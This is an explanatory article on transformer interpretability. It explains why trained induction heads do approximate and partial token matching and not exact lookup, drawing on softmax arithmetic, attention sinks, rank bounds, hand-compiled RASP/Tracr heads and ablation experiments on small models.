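# Approximate matching in attention heads: why a trained head finds partial token matches and not exact lookups

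## What an exact lookup does and what an attention head computes

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the neural-network design behind almost all large language models. It carries information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. A large model contains many hundreds of heads, and interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the parts of a trained network compute, have found that some behave a little like short computer programs. The best-known example is the induction head. If an unfamiliar name, "Orla Venn", appears early in a document and "Orla" turns up again later, an induction head places most of its attention weight on the earlier "Venn" and raises the probability that "Venn" comes next.

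An attention head scores every earlier position by a similarity learned in training and returns a weighted average of what those positions hold, so a word that only resembles the current one can get most of the weight. Teaching demonstrations often describe this behaviour as an exact lookup that finds where the current word occurred earlier and copies what followed. That is a fair prediction of what a trained head will do on repeated text, but it is wrong for texts with no exact match and, less obviously, for texts with several matches and for very long texts.

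### The lookup as a program

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary that often has 50,000 or more entries. An exact lookup over tokens takes six lines of Python.

```python
def lookup(tokens):
    current = tokens[-1]
    for j in range(len(tokens) - 2, -1, -1):   # latest earlier position first
        if tokens[j] == current:
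            return tokens[j + 1]
    return None                                # no earlier occurrence
```

Given "the cat sat on the", the loop searches back to the first "the" and returns "cat". Given "the cats slept while the cat", it returns `None`, because "cats" and "cat" are different tokens and the `==` test doesn't measure how similar they are. If the current token occurred five times before, the loop uses only the latest occurrence. Adding a thousand tokens in the middle of the text doesn't change the result unless one of them is the current token.

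A database lookup doesn't have to be exact. *Queries, Keys, and Values*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, lists exact match, approximate match and top-k (return the k best candidates) as operations that simple code can run over stored key-value pairs. It then introduces attention as a weighted sum over such pairs.

### The attention formula

A transformer keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each position in the text. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector that stands for that token, and every layer adds its results to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Each vector has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A head in the first layer may add information about the previous word to the vector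 at "sat", which already holds information about "sat" itself, and a head in the second layer can then read both.

Each head has four learned matrices. Three of them turn the vector at a position into a query, a key and a value. The head matches the query at the current position against the keys and passes on information from the values. The fourth matrix turns the result into a vector that fits the residual stream.

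```
query, key, value:   q_i = W_Q x_i     k_j = W_K x_j     v_j = W_V x_j
attention score:     s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d
attention weight:    a_ij = exp(s_ij) / (sum of exp(s_im) over all m ≤ i)
output at i:         W_O × (sum of a_ij v_j over all j ≤ i)
```

Here x is the residual-stream vector, i is the current position, and j is any position up to and including i. The head dimension d is the number of coordinates in each query and key. It is 64 in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers often study. The third line is the softmax function, which exponentiates each score to make it positive, then divides by the total so that the weights sum to one. An exact lookup would be the special case in which one weight equals 1 and all the others equal 0. Softmax can approach this but can't reach it with finite scores.

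Substituting the first line into the second shows that the score depends on W_Q and W_K only through their product. The output likewise depends on W_O and W_V only through their product. Elhage and colleagues therefore split a head into a QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and an OV circuit, which determines what it writes from there. They support the split with a thought experiment in which they run the model once, record all the attention weights, and run it again with the attention weights frozen at those values. In an attention-only model, the second run is a linear function of the tokens.

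The split between the QK and OV circuits causes errors that a stored table would avoid. A table can record that "keep … in" continues with "mind" and "keep … at" with "bay". If a single head raises the probability of both phrases, it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the QK circuit handles only the pairing of "keep" with "in" or "at", and the OV circuit only the pairing of "keep" with a continuation. Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in one-layer models.

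The QK circuit computes a score that changes smoothly with the token vectors, and it has no test for whether two tokens are the same. Tokens with similar vectors therefore tend to get similar scores. A head with 64 coordinates also cannot give each of 50,000 tokens a key at right angles to all the others. Training may separate "cat" from "cats" in a particular head, but the formula does not require it.

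### How two heads complete a repeated pair

A single head working on the bare embeddings cannot carry out the lookup, even approximately. The program compares the current token with the token at position j and returns the one at j + 1, whereas a head takes its value from the same position it scored. For a head to attend to "sat" because "cat" came just before it, the vector at "sat" must already contain information about "cat", which a head in an earlier layer has to put there. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains that this is why one-layer models do not form induction heads.

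Suppose a model is reading the text "the cat sat down and the cat" and is about to predict what follows the second "cat". At each position, a previous-token head in the first layer puts nearly all its attention weight on the position just before. Its OV circuit copies information about that neighbour into the current position. The vector at "sat" now contains both the token "sat" and the information that "cat" preceded it.

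In the second layer, the induction head builds its query from the current token and its keys from these records. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, where one head's output feeds another head's keys. The head compares the query for "cat" with the record "the" at the first "cat", the record "cat" at "sat", the record "sat" at "down", and so on. The record at "sat" scores highest, so the attention weight goes there. The OV circuit then reads the token "sat" and writes a vector that raises the probability of "sat" as the next token. Olsson and colleagues note that the word "sat" has almost no influence on whether the head attends to it, but completely determines what the head then copies.

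Elhage and colleagues tested this account on a two-layer model without the MLP layers that process each position separately in an ordinary transformer. They gave it a random sequence of tokens three times in a row, so the usual statistics of English were no help, and the induction heads still attended to the right successors. They also found that the matrix that compares the records with the current token had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues, as one would expect if it favours pairs of equal tokens.

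That second check does little to separate exact from approximate matching, because positive eigenvalues fit both about equally well. For the OV circuit, the same paper explains that a positive eigenvalue can stand for a group of tokens that raise one another's probability, perhaps all the plural words or just the different capitalisations of a single word. A comparison matrix made up of such groups would match "cat" with both "cat" and "Cat". The paper's summary is that induction heads repeat earlier sequences "both exactly and approximately".

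### Defining a head by its behaviour

Once a model has MLP layers, its weights are much harder to read in this way. Olsson and colleagues wanted to study 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters, so they defined induction heads by their behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that would come next if the pattern repeated (prefix matching) and its output raises the probability of that token (copying).

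To measure the first property, they drew 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, and repeated the sequence four times after a start token. The prefix-matching score is the head's average attention weight from each token to the tokens that came right after the same token in earlier repeats. (The paper's appendix describes the target as the tokens that "preceded" the earlier copy, but the definition in the main text makes clear that it is the tokens that followed.) They averaged each score over ten sequences. The heads' scores formed a continuum, with a recognisable group far above chance.

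A head can meet this behavioural definition without using the two-head mechanism. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of another mechanism, in which an earlier head attends from the current token to its previous copies and retrieves their position in the text. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the result. In this case the earlier head compares the tokens, so a near match would presumably arise there. Olsson and colleagues also often observed induction heads that perform "a fuzzy match over several preceding tokens", which the minimal mechanism does not cover because it records only one neighbour.

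A head can get a high prefix-matching score without matching tokens exactly. The test sequence has 25 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 65,000. These will seldom include both "cat" and "cats", so a head that confuses the two words can score as well as one that distinguishes them. Testing for exact matching requires comparing the exact rule with what the head does on ordinary text. In a replication published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research found that the exact rule recovers much, but not all, of a trained head's effect.

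### "Cat" and "cats"

This example uses invented scores to show what the formula does when matches are unequal. The current token is "cat", and the head weighs six earlier positions. One follows "cat" and holds "purred", one follows "cats" and holds "hissed", and one follows "dog" and holds "barked". The other three follow unrelated words.

| Word before the position | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Weight without the exact match |
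|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 6 | 403.4 | 0.86 | (deleted) |
| cats | 4 | 54.6 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| dog | 2 | 7.4 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| three others, together | 0 each | 3.0 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The range from 0 to 6 is realistic. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) ran about 4,000 tokens of code through two open Google models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, and measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores in each head. The gap averaged 5.7 and 5.8, respectively.

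When the exact match is present, the head behaves much like the program, putting most of its weight on "purred" and a little on "hissed". Without the exact match, the program returns `None`, but the head puts 0.84 of its weight on "hissed", almost as much as it had put on "purred", and its output is about as strong as before.

Whether that counts as an error depends on the text. If cats hiss in this document, "hissed" is a sensible guess about what the cat will do, and making it helps a model trained to predict text. Exact matching can also be the wrong test because of how text is split into tokens. Many tokenizers store " Ralph", with its leading space, as one token but split "Ralph" into "R" and "alph" when no space comes before it, as after an opening quotation mark. The program would then search for an earlier "R" and miss every earlier " Ralph". Elhage and colleagues observed heads in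 one-layer models that attend from "R" to " Ralph" and then predict "alph". Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads in large models are best seen as a nearest-neighbour search through the context, which finds something like A and predicts something like what followed it. They say they cannot yet prove this from the weights.

The attention weights don't record how good the best match was, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If 2 were added to every score that remains after the deletion, "cats" would score 6, as the exact match did, but the weights would not change. When a later layer receives the output, the weights therefore don't indicate whether the best match was excellent or only the least bad one.

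### The attention sink as a partial failure signal

Trained models partly make up for this with an attention sink, a token (often the first in the sequence) that takes the attention weight when nothing else matches well. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that sinks appear in autoregressive language models generally, including small ones, and likens them to a bias in the keys that stores spare attention and need not add anything to the output. The usual explanation, which the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) also gives, is that softmax has to distribute its full weight even when no key is relevant. For example, when the current token has no earlier copy, the induction heads described by Elhage and colleagues attend to the start token, whose value vector is small, so they write almost nothing.

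*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax heads need an attention sink on at least one task. The model must output the average of all preceding tokens when a marked trigger token appears, and zero everywhere else. In a one-layer softmax model, the weight on the first token at every non-trigger position must approach one as the error approaches zero. Roughly, softmax weights must sum to one, so the weight has to fall somewhere. If it fell on ordinary tokens while the output stayed at zero, the head would have to map their content to zero, leaving nothing to average when the trigger arrives. Attention that uses the ReLU function, which sets negative scores to zero and does not force the weights to sum to one, solves the same task without a sink. Ran-Milo points to similar behaviour in real models, such as a head in Gemma 7B that responds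 to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token.

In that task, though, a flag in the input marks the trigger, and no other tokens resemble it. A lookup for "cat" also has to reject near matches such as "cats". Suppose we add a first token to the example, a sink with a score of 5 and a value close to zero. With "cat" present, the sink takes 0.24 of the weight and "cat" keeps 0.65. With "cat" deleted, the sink takes 0.70 and "cats" only 0.26, so the output is faint, somewhat like a lookup returning "not found". But if the sink's score is 3, "cats" still takes 0.64 after the deletion. The sink acts as a soft threshold. It suppresses a near match only by outscoring it, and a sink strong enough to do that also takes weight from the exact matches the head is supposed to find.

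*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) describes a 160-million-parameter model with a variant of softmax whose weights need not sum to one. The model still used its first tokens as sinks, and adding a dedicated placeholder token to the start of every training text worked better than changing the softmax formula.

### Several matches, and long contexts

A head returns a weighted average over positions, while the program returns one item. If the example contains a second exact match, followed by "slept", then "purred" and "slept" get 0.46 each, and the output raises the probability of both. That is reasonable when a word has had more than one continuation, but it also lets several weak matches outweigh a strong one. For example, eight positions that follow "cats", with a score of 4 each, together get more weight than a single position that follows "cat" with a score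 of 6.

Blending also discards the number of matches. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) gives an example from the card game SET, in which a player looks for pairs of cards on the table that complete a set with a card in hand. In one deal, four pairs qualify. Softmax gives each about a quarter of the weight, and if all four lead to the same answer, the average is the same as it would be with one match. Mohsenvand instead proposes keeping the best score and a count of the candidates that tie for it.

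The weight on a match also depends on the rest of the text. Adding 400 unrelated tokens with a score of 0 to the original example lowers the weight on the exact match from 0.86 to 0.46, and adding 4,000 lowers it to 0.09, though the match itself has not changed. Veličković and colleagues prove that if the highest and lowest scores in a head differ by δ, no single weight among n tokens can exceed exp(δ)/n. They also show that this spread is bounded in any transformer with a finite vocabulary, so every softmax head must spread its weight thinly once the text is long enough. A head with the average spread they measured in Gemma 2B could put at most about 7 per cent of its weight on any one of 4,000 tokens. With the widest spread they found in that model, 14.8, the bound does not stop one token from taking nearly all the weight until the text runs to millions of tokens. Some heads can therefore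 stay sharp over a long document, but the average head cannot. For a match to hold half the weight when n other tokens score 0, its score has to be about the natural logarithm of n, which is 6 for 400 tokens, 8.3 for 4,000 and 11.5 for 100,000.

A sharper softmax would not by itself turn the head into an exact lookup. Doubling all the scores in the example raises the weight on the exact match from 0.86 to 0.98, but with "cat" deleted, "cats" then gets 0.98 as well. In the limit, where the head picks the highest score, it becomes a nearest-neighbour search that always returns something. Whether sharpening helps depends on whether the scores are right. In one of Mohsenvand's experiments, a network had to find the item of highest priority in a set. Trained on sets of at most 16 items with a soft count of its comparisons, it was right only 42 per cent of the time on sets of 4,096. The same weights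 with a hard count were right at least 99.96 per cent of the time, so the comparisons were sound and the soft count caused the errors. Veličković and colleagues warn that in a trained transformer the wrong item may have the highest score, in which case a hard choice makes accuracy worse.

### Approximate matches and partial matches

The example shows an approximate match, which is a high attention score between a query token and a different but similar token. A partial match needs contexts of at least two tokens, where some tokens are identical and others differ. Suppose the current context is "black cat" and the earlier text contains "white cat". The pair is a partial match because "cat" appears in both, and this doesn't depend on treating "black" and "white" as similar. A program that required both words to be identical would reject the pair.

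Heads can produce partial matches because contributions to a score add up. Elhage and colleagues mention two-layer models in which an early head attends somewhat further back than the previous token, presumably so that the induction head can match on more than one word. If agreement on the latest word adds 4 to the score and agreement on the word before it adds 2, a position that follows "black cat" scores 6, one that follows "white cat" scores 4, and one that follows "black dog" scores 2. These are the scores in the table above, so they give the same weights, including 0.84 for the runner-up when the full match is removed.

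An experimenter therefore cannot tell from the attention weights alone whether a match is approximate or partial. The two lead to different mistakes, because the head copies what followed a different word after an approximate match, and what followed the right word in the wrong context after a partial one. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to edit the text and measure how much the attention weight changes. For example, they could replace "cats" with an unrelated word, or change "white" to "black" and leave "cat" alone.

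## Building an exact-match head by hand, and what 64 dimensions can hold

A person can make an attention head match tokens exactly by setting its weights by hand. They give each token in the vocabulary its own coordinate, so that different tokens score zero with each other, then multiply all the scores by a large number, so that softmax puts nearly all the weight on the match. This takes one coordinate per token, but GPT-2 small has 50,257 tokens and only 64 coordinates in each head.

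A head with 64 coordinates cannot produce the table of scores that defines equality. But it can still give the right token the highest score, and if the scores are scaled up enough, it can match exactly. So the small size of a head doesn't explain why trained heads match approximately, and most of the explanation seems to lie in training.

### An exact head in RASP and Tracr

RASP is a small programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) to describe what a transformer can compute. Its `select` operation applies a yes-or-no test to every pair of positions, and its `aggregate` operation averages the values at the positions that passed. If none passed, `aggregate` returns a default value such as 0. Looking up what followed the current token takes three lines:

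```
prev  = aggregate(select(indices, indices - 1, ==), tokens)  # record the token before each position
match = select(prev, tokens, ==)                             # find records equal to the current token
next  = aggregate(match, tokens)                             # read the tokens at those positions
```

The first line acts as a previous-token head, and the other two act as an induction head. RASP-L, the variant in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), keeps the yes-or-no test and the default output. Its `select` covers only the current and earlier positions by default.

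Softmax has no default output. Weiss and colleagues describe an attention pattern with similar high scores for selected pairs and strongly negative scores for the rest, but they do not produce the weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler of the same name that turns RASP programs into the weights of a working transformer.

Tracr stores each token as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in that token's coordinate and 0 everywhere else. For an equality test, a matching pair scores 1 and any other pair scores 0. The compiler adds a start token that scores ½ for every query, then multiplies all scores by 100. A match then scores 100, the start token 50, and every other token 0, including "cats" and "dog". When a match exists, the start token's weight is about e⁻⁵⁰, or 2 × 10⁻²². When there is no match, the start token gets nearly all the weight, which shows that the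 lookup failed. Drawing half the weight away from it would take about 5 × 10²¹ unrelated tokens, far more than any real text contains.

The same method can exclude partial matches. To require that two words both agree, Lindner and colleagues add the scores of the two tests and set the start token's score to 1.5. A full match scores 2 and a half match scores 1. If the current context is "black cat", an earlier "white cat" scores 50 points below the start token after scaling. The method doesn't work for matching when either word agrees, because a position that passes both tests would outscore one that passes a single test, and the large multiplier would then exclude the lower-scoring position. Lindner and colleagues prove that, apart from special cases, no choice of scores avoids this.

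Training can also produce an exact matcher if the task requires one. Weiss and colleagues trained a one-layer, one-head transformer to report how often each letter occurs in a string that begins with a start token. It reached 100 per cent test accuracy, and its attention pattern matched the RASP program, though nothing in the training specified that pattern. Of the eight tasks they tried, this was the only one they marked as a full match. In the program, each letter attends equally to all its copies and to the start token, so the count can be calculated from the start token's share of the attention. Unlike text prediction, this task requires exact matching. Attention to similar letters would make the count wrong, so training discourages near matches.

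### The rank bound

The scores of all token pairs form a table with one row for each query token and one column for each key token. Each entry is the dot product of a 64-number query and a 64-number key, so the table is the product of a 50,257 × 64 matrix and a 64 × 50,257 matrix. Its rank is therefore at most 64, meaning that some 64 columns can be scaled and added to produce all the others. The table for equality is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and its rank is 50,257.

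A more powerful network in front of the head doesn't raise the rank limit. Chlon and Chlon (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity*, prove a rank lemma that covers any way of computing queries and keys from individual tokens. Each match score is still a sum of 64 products, so the table of scores has rank at most 64. Conversely, for any table of rank at most 64, some choice of queries and keys produces it.

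The identity matrix has 50,257 equally strong directions, and a rank-64 table can keep only 64 of them. Measured by squared error, even the best possible head therefore retains only 64/50,257 of the matrix's squared size, or about 0.13 per cent.

Concern about this limit goes back at least to *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues, 2020), which compares the head dimension with the length of the text. If the dimension is at least the length, and the token vectors are linearly independent, the head's weights can be chosen to produce any attention pattern whose entries are all positive. If the dimension is smaller, no choice of weights works for some inputs and patterns. The proof of this second claim uses a one-dimensional head and two tokens represented by the numbers 1 and 0. The token represented by 0 has a query of 0, so it gives both positions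 the same score and always splits its attention evenly.

That proof shows that a head cannot produce some patterns, but matching is not necessarily one of them. They also measured only a small practical effect. They trained BERT-large, a 2018 Google language model, with 8, 16 and 32 heads while holding the number of parameters fixed, which cut the head dimension from 128 to 32. Its F1 score on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, fell from 90.9 to 90.5.

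Low rank hurts performance more when a task depends on the actual size of every score. One example is in-context regression, where the model has to infer a numerical rule from input-output pairs in the prompt. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) reports that transformers of various sizes failed at this unless the head dimension was nearly as large as the input dimension.

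### Giving the right token the highest score

For a lookup, the head only needs to give the matching key the highest score in its row, because softmax compares scores only within a row and scaling up the scores widens the margin. The scores don't have to be the exact ones and zeros of the identity matrix.

Two dimensions are enough for exact matching. Suppose n tokens are spaced equally around a unit circle, and each token's point serves as both its query and its key. The score of a pair is the cosine of the angle between their points, so a token scores 1 with itself and less with every other token. Its two neighbours score highest among the others, at cos(2π/n), which leaves a margin of 1 − cos(2π/n), or about 2π²/n².

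A third coordinate can supply a threshold. If it is 1 in every query and −c in every key, with c between cos(2π/n) and 1, then equal pairs score above zero and all others score below. A table's sign rank is the smallest dimension in which row and column vectors can have dot products that match the sign of every entry. *Sign rank versus VC dimension* (2015) gives the sign rank of the equality table, which has plus on the diagonal and minus elsewhere, as 3 when there are at least 4 tokens.

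The circle is useless in practice because its margin for 50,257 tokens is only about 8 × 10⁻⁹. To make a match outscore its neighbours by 6 points, we would have to multiply the scores by about 770 million. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic would round the match and its neighbours to the same number before we could multiply them.

64 dimensions leave far more room to separate tokens. If each token gets a random direction, again used as both query and key, the cosine between two unrelated tokens averages zero, with a typical size of 1/√64, or 0.125. Some tokens will be closer by chance, and for a typical token, the nearest of the other 50,256 has a cosine of about 0.49. An exact match has a cosine of 1, which leaves a margin of about 0.5, so a score scale of 12 is enough for a lead of about 6 points.

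Arranging the vectors more cleverly cannot reduce their largest overlap below the typical overlap of random vectors. *Some upper and lower bounds on PSD-rank* (2014) shows that an n × n table with ones on the diagonal and entries of at most ε elsewhere has rank at least n/(1 + ε²(n − 1)). For 50,257 tokens and a rank of 64, ε must be at least about 0.125.

This also shows why the figure of 0.13 per cent is misleading. We can choose a best rank-64 approximation whose diagonal entries all equal 64/50,257. Multiplying the whole table by 785 then makes the diagonal 1 and gives the other entries a typical size of 0.125, much like the table for random vectors. The squared error was large because there are 2.5 billion off-diagonal entries to add up and because the diagonal was small before rescaling, but the match can still have the highest score in its row.

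The required dimension also grows only slowly with vocabulary size. *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2025) quotes a theorem by Alon that keeping all overlaps among m tokens below ε requires a dimension of at least log m / (ε² log(1/ε)), up to a constant factor. Random vectors come close to this bound, needing about log m / ε² dimensions. Squaring GPT-2's vocabulary, to about 2.5 billion tokens, would therefore only about double the dimension needed for the same overlap.

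Random vectors even allow an exact lookup in 64 dimensions that also signals when there is no match. The vocabulary has about 1.3 billion pairs of tokens, and the closest pair should have a cosine of about 0.66. Suppose the score scale is 100, as in Tracr, and a start token scores 83 for every query. A true match then scores 100 and the worst false match about 66, so each is about 17 points from the start token. A 17-point gap makes one attention weight e¹⁷, or about 24 million, times the other. Even in a text of 100,000 tokens, the head would therefore attend almost entirely to the matches, or to the start token if there were none. The start token takes one coordinate, which changes these figures very little.

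### What happens at a score scale of 12

Trained heads generally work with smaller scores. At a scale of 12, the scores of an exact match and 1,000 unrelated tokens span about 16.5 points. The widest spread Veličković and colleagues measured in Gemma 2B was 14.8, so 12 is already a high estimate for a trained head.

The following figures are illustrative and assume random directions in 64 dimensions. An exact match contributes e¹², or 162,755, to the softmax total. An unrelated token contributes 3.02 on average. This is more than 1, even though the average cosine is zero, because a positive cosine raises the exponential more than an equally large negative one lowers it. With n unrelated tokens, the weight on the match is 162,755 / (162,755 + 3.02n). A similar token with a cosine of 0.8 replaces the exact match in the last column and contributes e⁹·⁶, or 14,765.

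| Unrelated tokens | Weight on the exact match | Weight on a similar token when there is no exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| 100,000 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The decline down each column follows from arithmetic and doesn't predict how any particular trained model will behave on long texts. Part of the decline comes from fitting the vocabulary into 64 dimensions. With one-hot vectors and the same scale, each unrelated token would add 1 to the softmax denominator instead of 3.02, and the match would keep 0.62 of the attention weight among 100,000 tokens.

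Chance resemblance does little harm in short texts. Suppose the text has no exact match but happens to contain the current token's nearest neighbour in the whole vocabulary, with a cosine of 0.49. Among 1,000 unrelated tokens, that neighbour gets only about 0.10 of the weight, compared with 0.83 for the similar token. Strong approximate matches therefore need vectors that are much more alike than nearest neighbours among 50,257 random directions in 64 dimensions usually are.

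### Treating all tokens alike

A few tokens are affected much more than others. If the current token belongs to the closest pair in the vocabulary, with a cosine of about 0.66, the other token in the pair gets nearly half the weight in the same test. Which two tokens form that pair depends only on the random draw.

A head can treat all tokens exactly alike if the vocabulary is small. Three tokens at the corners of an equilateral triangle each have a cosine of −½ with both of the others, so two dimensions are enough for three tokens. Four tokens need three dimensions, where they can sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, because four tokens evenly spaced on a circle would each be at right angles to two of the others and opposite the third. In general, n tokens need n − 1 dimensions, so a head with 64 dimensions can treat at most 65 tokens alike.

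Chlon and Chlon derive this from a more general result. A symmetry is a change to the inputs that leaves the right answer the same, such as relabelling a vocabulary whose tokens are all equally likely. The symmetry divides the directions a head could use into blocks, and a head that respects it must use each block whole or not at all. For n interchangeable tokens, the blocks have sizes 1 and n − 1. Reproducing the equality scores takes both blocks, or n dimensions. But the block of size 1 only adds the same constant to every score, which doesn't change the softmax output, so n − 1 dimensions are enough. A symmetric head with fewer than n − 1 dimensions gives every pair the same score, so any useful head that small must represent some tokens better than others.

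Their experiments used directions in three-dimensional space, where the symmetry is rotation. The cosine of two directions is a sum of three products, one for each axis. A head with two dimensions does best by keeping two of the products and dropping the third, so its scores change when both directions rotate together. For the similarity they chose, the blocks have sizes 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, so whole blocks exactly fill a head with 1, 4, 9 or 16 dimensions.

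Chlon and Chlon wrote down these predictions before training. They then fitted heads of dimension 1 to 20 to the similarity by squared error, with a separate small network computing the queries and keys. They measured how much the scores changed when both inputs were rotated together. The mean squared change was 0.002 to 0.007 at the four predicted dimensions and 0.20 to 0.87 at all the others.

Softmax attention followed the theory less closely. Because the constant block is free, the predicted dimensions become 3, 8 and 15. When the target attention was nearly flat, spread over the equivalent of about 60 of 64 keys, the head of dimension 8 was symmetric as predicted. When the target was more peaked, at about 24 of 64 keys, that head broke the symmetry and still beat the best whole-block head Chlon and Chlon could build. Its error was 0.208 against 0.259, measured by KL divergence, which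 quantifies how much two probability distributions differ. Asymmetric heads won at 16 of the 20 dimensions. At dimension 10 the trained head was asymmetric but worse than the symmetric alternative, so limited capacity could not explain the asymmetry. Chlon and Chlon attribute it to training having settled on a poorer solution.

The exact formula for how much symmetry increases the loss applies to squared error, and to softmax only in the flat limit, whereas a head that has found a match is sharply peaked. The hand-built head shows how much squared error and softmax can differ. At a score scale of 100, its scores are uneven, as they must be in 64 dimensions, but its weight on a true match differs between tokens by less than one part in ten million. At a scale of 12, the weights are visibly uneven. Chlon and Chlon did not train a head on token identity, and they point out that real vocabularies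 are far from uniform, so how much trained heads favour some tokens has to be measured. They also note that in a deep model an earlier layer can copy one token's features to the other token's position, where an MLP layer can compare them without using the head's 64 dimensions.

### What training adds

The hand-built heads relied on choosing a vector freely for every token, which a head in the first layer of GPT-2 small can't do. Choosing every token's query independently would take 3.2 million numbers. The head's query matrix, which turns a 768-coordinate residual-stream vector into a 64-coordinate query, has only 49,152 entries, fewer than one for each token in the vocabulary. The head therefore has to use the directions that the embeddings provide. If the embeddings of "cat" and "cats" are close, their queries will be close too, unless the matrix amplifies the difference, which uses some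 of the 64 dimensions.

Training tends to bring such embeddings close together. "Cat" and "cats" occur in similar contexts and call for similar predictions, so training adjusts their vectors in similar ways. MLP layers can separate them before a later head reads them, but they learn to do this only where it improves prediction.

Exact matching would often make prediction worse. Suppose "cat" has not appeared earlier in a text but "cats" has, and the word that followed "cats" is also the right word after "cat" 10 per cent of the time. The rest of the model gives that word a probability of only 0.1 per cent. Using the near match to raise the probability to 10 per cent lowers the average log loss, the quantity that training minimises, by about half a bit per prediction. An exact head would miss this gain. These numbers are invented, but there is a gain whenever the near match is right more often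 than the probability from the rest of the model implies. In the letter-counting head of Weiss and colleagues, by contrast, any weight on a similar letter made the answer worse.

Lindner and colleagues showed on a small scale how gradient descent, the usual training method, replaces separate coordinates with shared ones. They trained a single matrix to compress the residual stream of compiled models into fewer dimensions, leaving all other weights fixed. They reduced a model that computes the fraction of earlier tokens equal to "x" from 14 dimensions to 6 with no loss of performance. In a version with 8 dimensions, the coordinate for the token "x" and the variable that indicates whether a token is "x" partly shared a direction. The team attributes this to the similar information they contain.

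The second example, a model that sorts numbers, bears more directly on matching. It computes each number's target position and moves the number there, using an equality test between target and actual positions. The compiled version stored the target position as a one-hot vector, which keeps all positions equally far apart. The compressed version sorted almost perfectly, but it appeared to store the target position as a magnitude along a single dimension, where position 3 is closer to position 4 than to position 9. The compression aimed to reproduce a known program, not to model language, so the experiment shows only that gradient descent can find graded codes, not that words end up with them.

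Bhargav and Gu (2024), in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, found heads in a trained model whose whole QK circuit resembled the identity matrix. They had trained a three-layer transformer to continue sequences of 40-number vectors, where each vector was the previous one multiplied by a constant, plus a fixed vector. The heads, which were in the last layer, attended to earlier vectors that resembled the current one and subtracted them, correcting an overestimate from the first layer. When Bhargav and Gu replaced the QK circuits of five of these heads with random rank-64 approximations of the identity, the model's error stayed at 0.0001.

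They take this as strong evidence that the circuits are low-rank approximations of the identity. But the test was easy, because the residual stream had only 128 dimensions and a rank-64 matrix could keep half of the identity's squared size, compared with 0.13 per cent for GPT-2's vocabulary. They also didn't report what happens when a random matrix unrelated to the identity replaces the circuits, so it is unclear how much the model's accuracy depended on the circuits. These heads also weren't doing a lookup, because a head with an identity matrix as its QK circuit scores two vectors by their dot product and so responds to similar vectors as well as identical ones.

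## Induction heads in two-layer models, tested against the exact-match description

The models in these experiments are small, with two attention layers and no MLP layers, so researchers can replace one part of a head's computation and measure how much worse the predictions get. In one test, an exact-match rule accounted for about two-thirds of an induction head's contribution to prediction, and matches on two consecutive tokens accounted for another tenth. Approximate matching explains only some of the rest. Another part comes from a tendency to repeat names that have already appeared in the text, whether or not anything matches.

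### Replacing the scores with an exact rule

The most direct test is a replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. It is described in one paragraph of the comments published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. Scherlis's team replaced a head's attention scores with idealised ones and measured how much the loss rose. They compared this with the rise from ablating the head, which means replacing its output with something uninformative, such as zeros. For example, if ablation raises the loss by 0.10 and the idealised scores raise it by 0.035, the idealised scores recover 65 per cent of the difference.

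For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous position recovered 99 per cent. This head behaves very nearly like a line of a program, but it selects by position, so similarity between tokens doesn't affect its choice. For the induction head, attending to the first token and to whatever followed an exact earlier copy of the current token recovered about 65 per cent. Adding matches on two tokens, where the second token of "A B" attends to whatever followed an earlier "A B", recovered another 10 percentage points.

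Scherlis doesn't say what makes up the remaining quarter. Some of it could be near matches such as "cat" with "cats". But the idealised rule also has to fix how much weight goes to the first token and how to divide the rest among several matches. If it divides the weight badly, it will lose some of the head's effect even if the head only matches exactly. Scherlis found "some fuzzy matching of semantically similar tokens" in the OV circuit, which affects what the head copies after finding a match.

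### Resampling ablation

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduces a way to test claims about which information a component uses. If a claim implies that some input doesn't matter, the experimenter replaces that input with the value it had on another, randomly chosen text. This is called resampling ablation. For example, to test the claim that an induction head's value depends only on the embedding of the token it attends to, the experimenter runs the model on "the cat sat down and the cat", but computes the head's values using first-layer outputs from an unrelated news story, leaving the embedding of "sat" in place. If the claim is right, the model should predict about as well as before.

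Researchers more often set a component's output to zero or to its average. Redwood Research objects that this changes the model as well as removing information, because later layers may depend on the output having its usual range of values. A resampled output keeps that range and loses only its connection to the current text.

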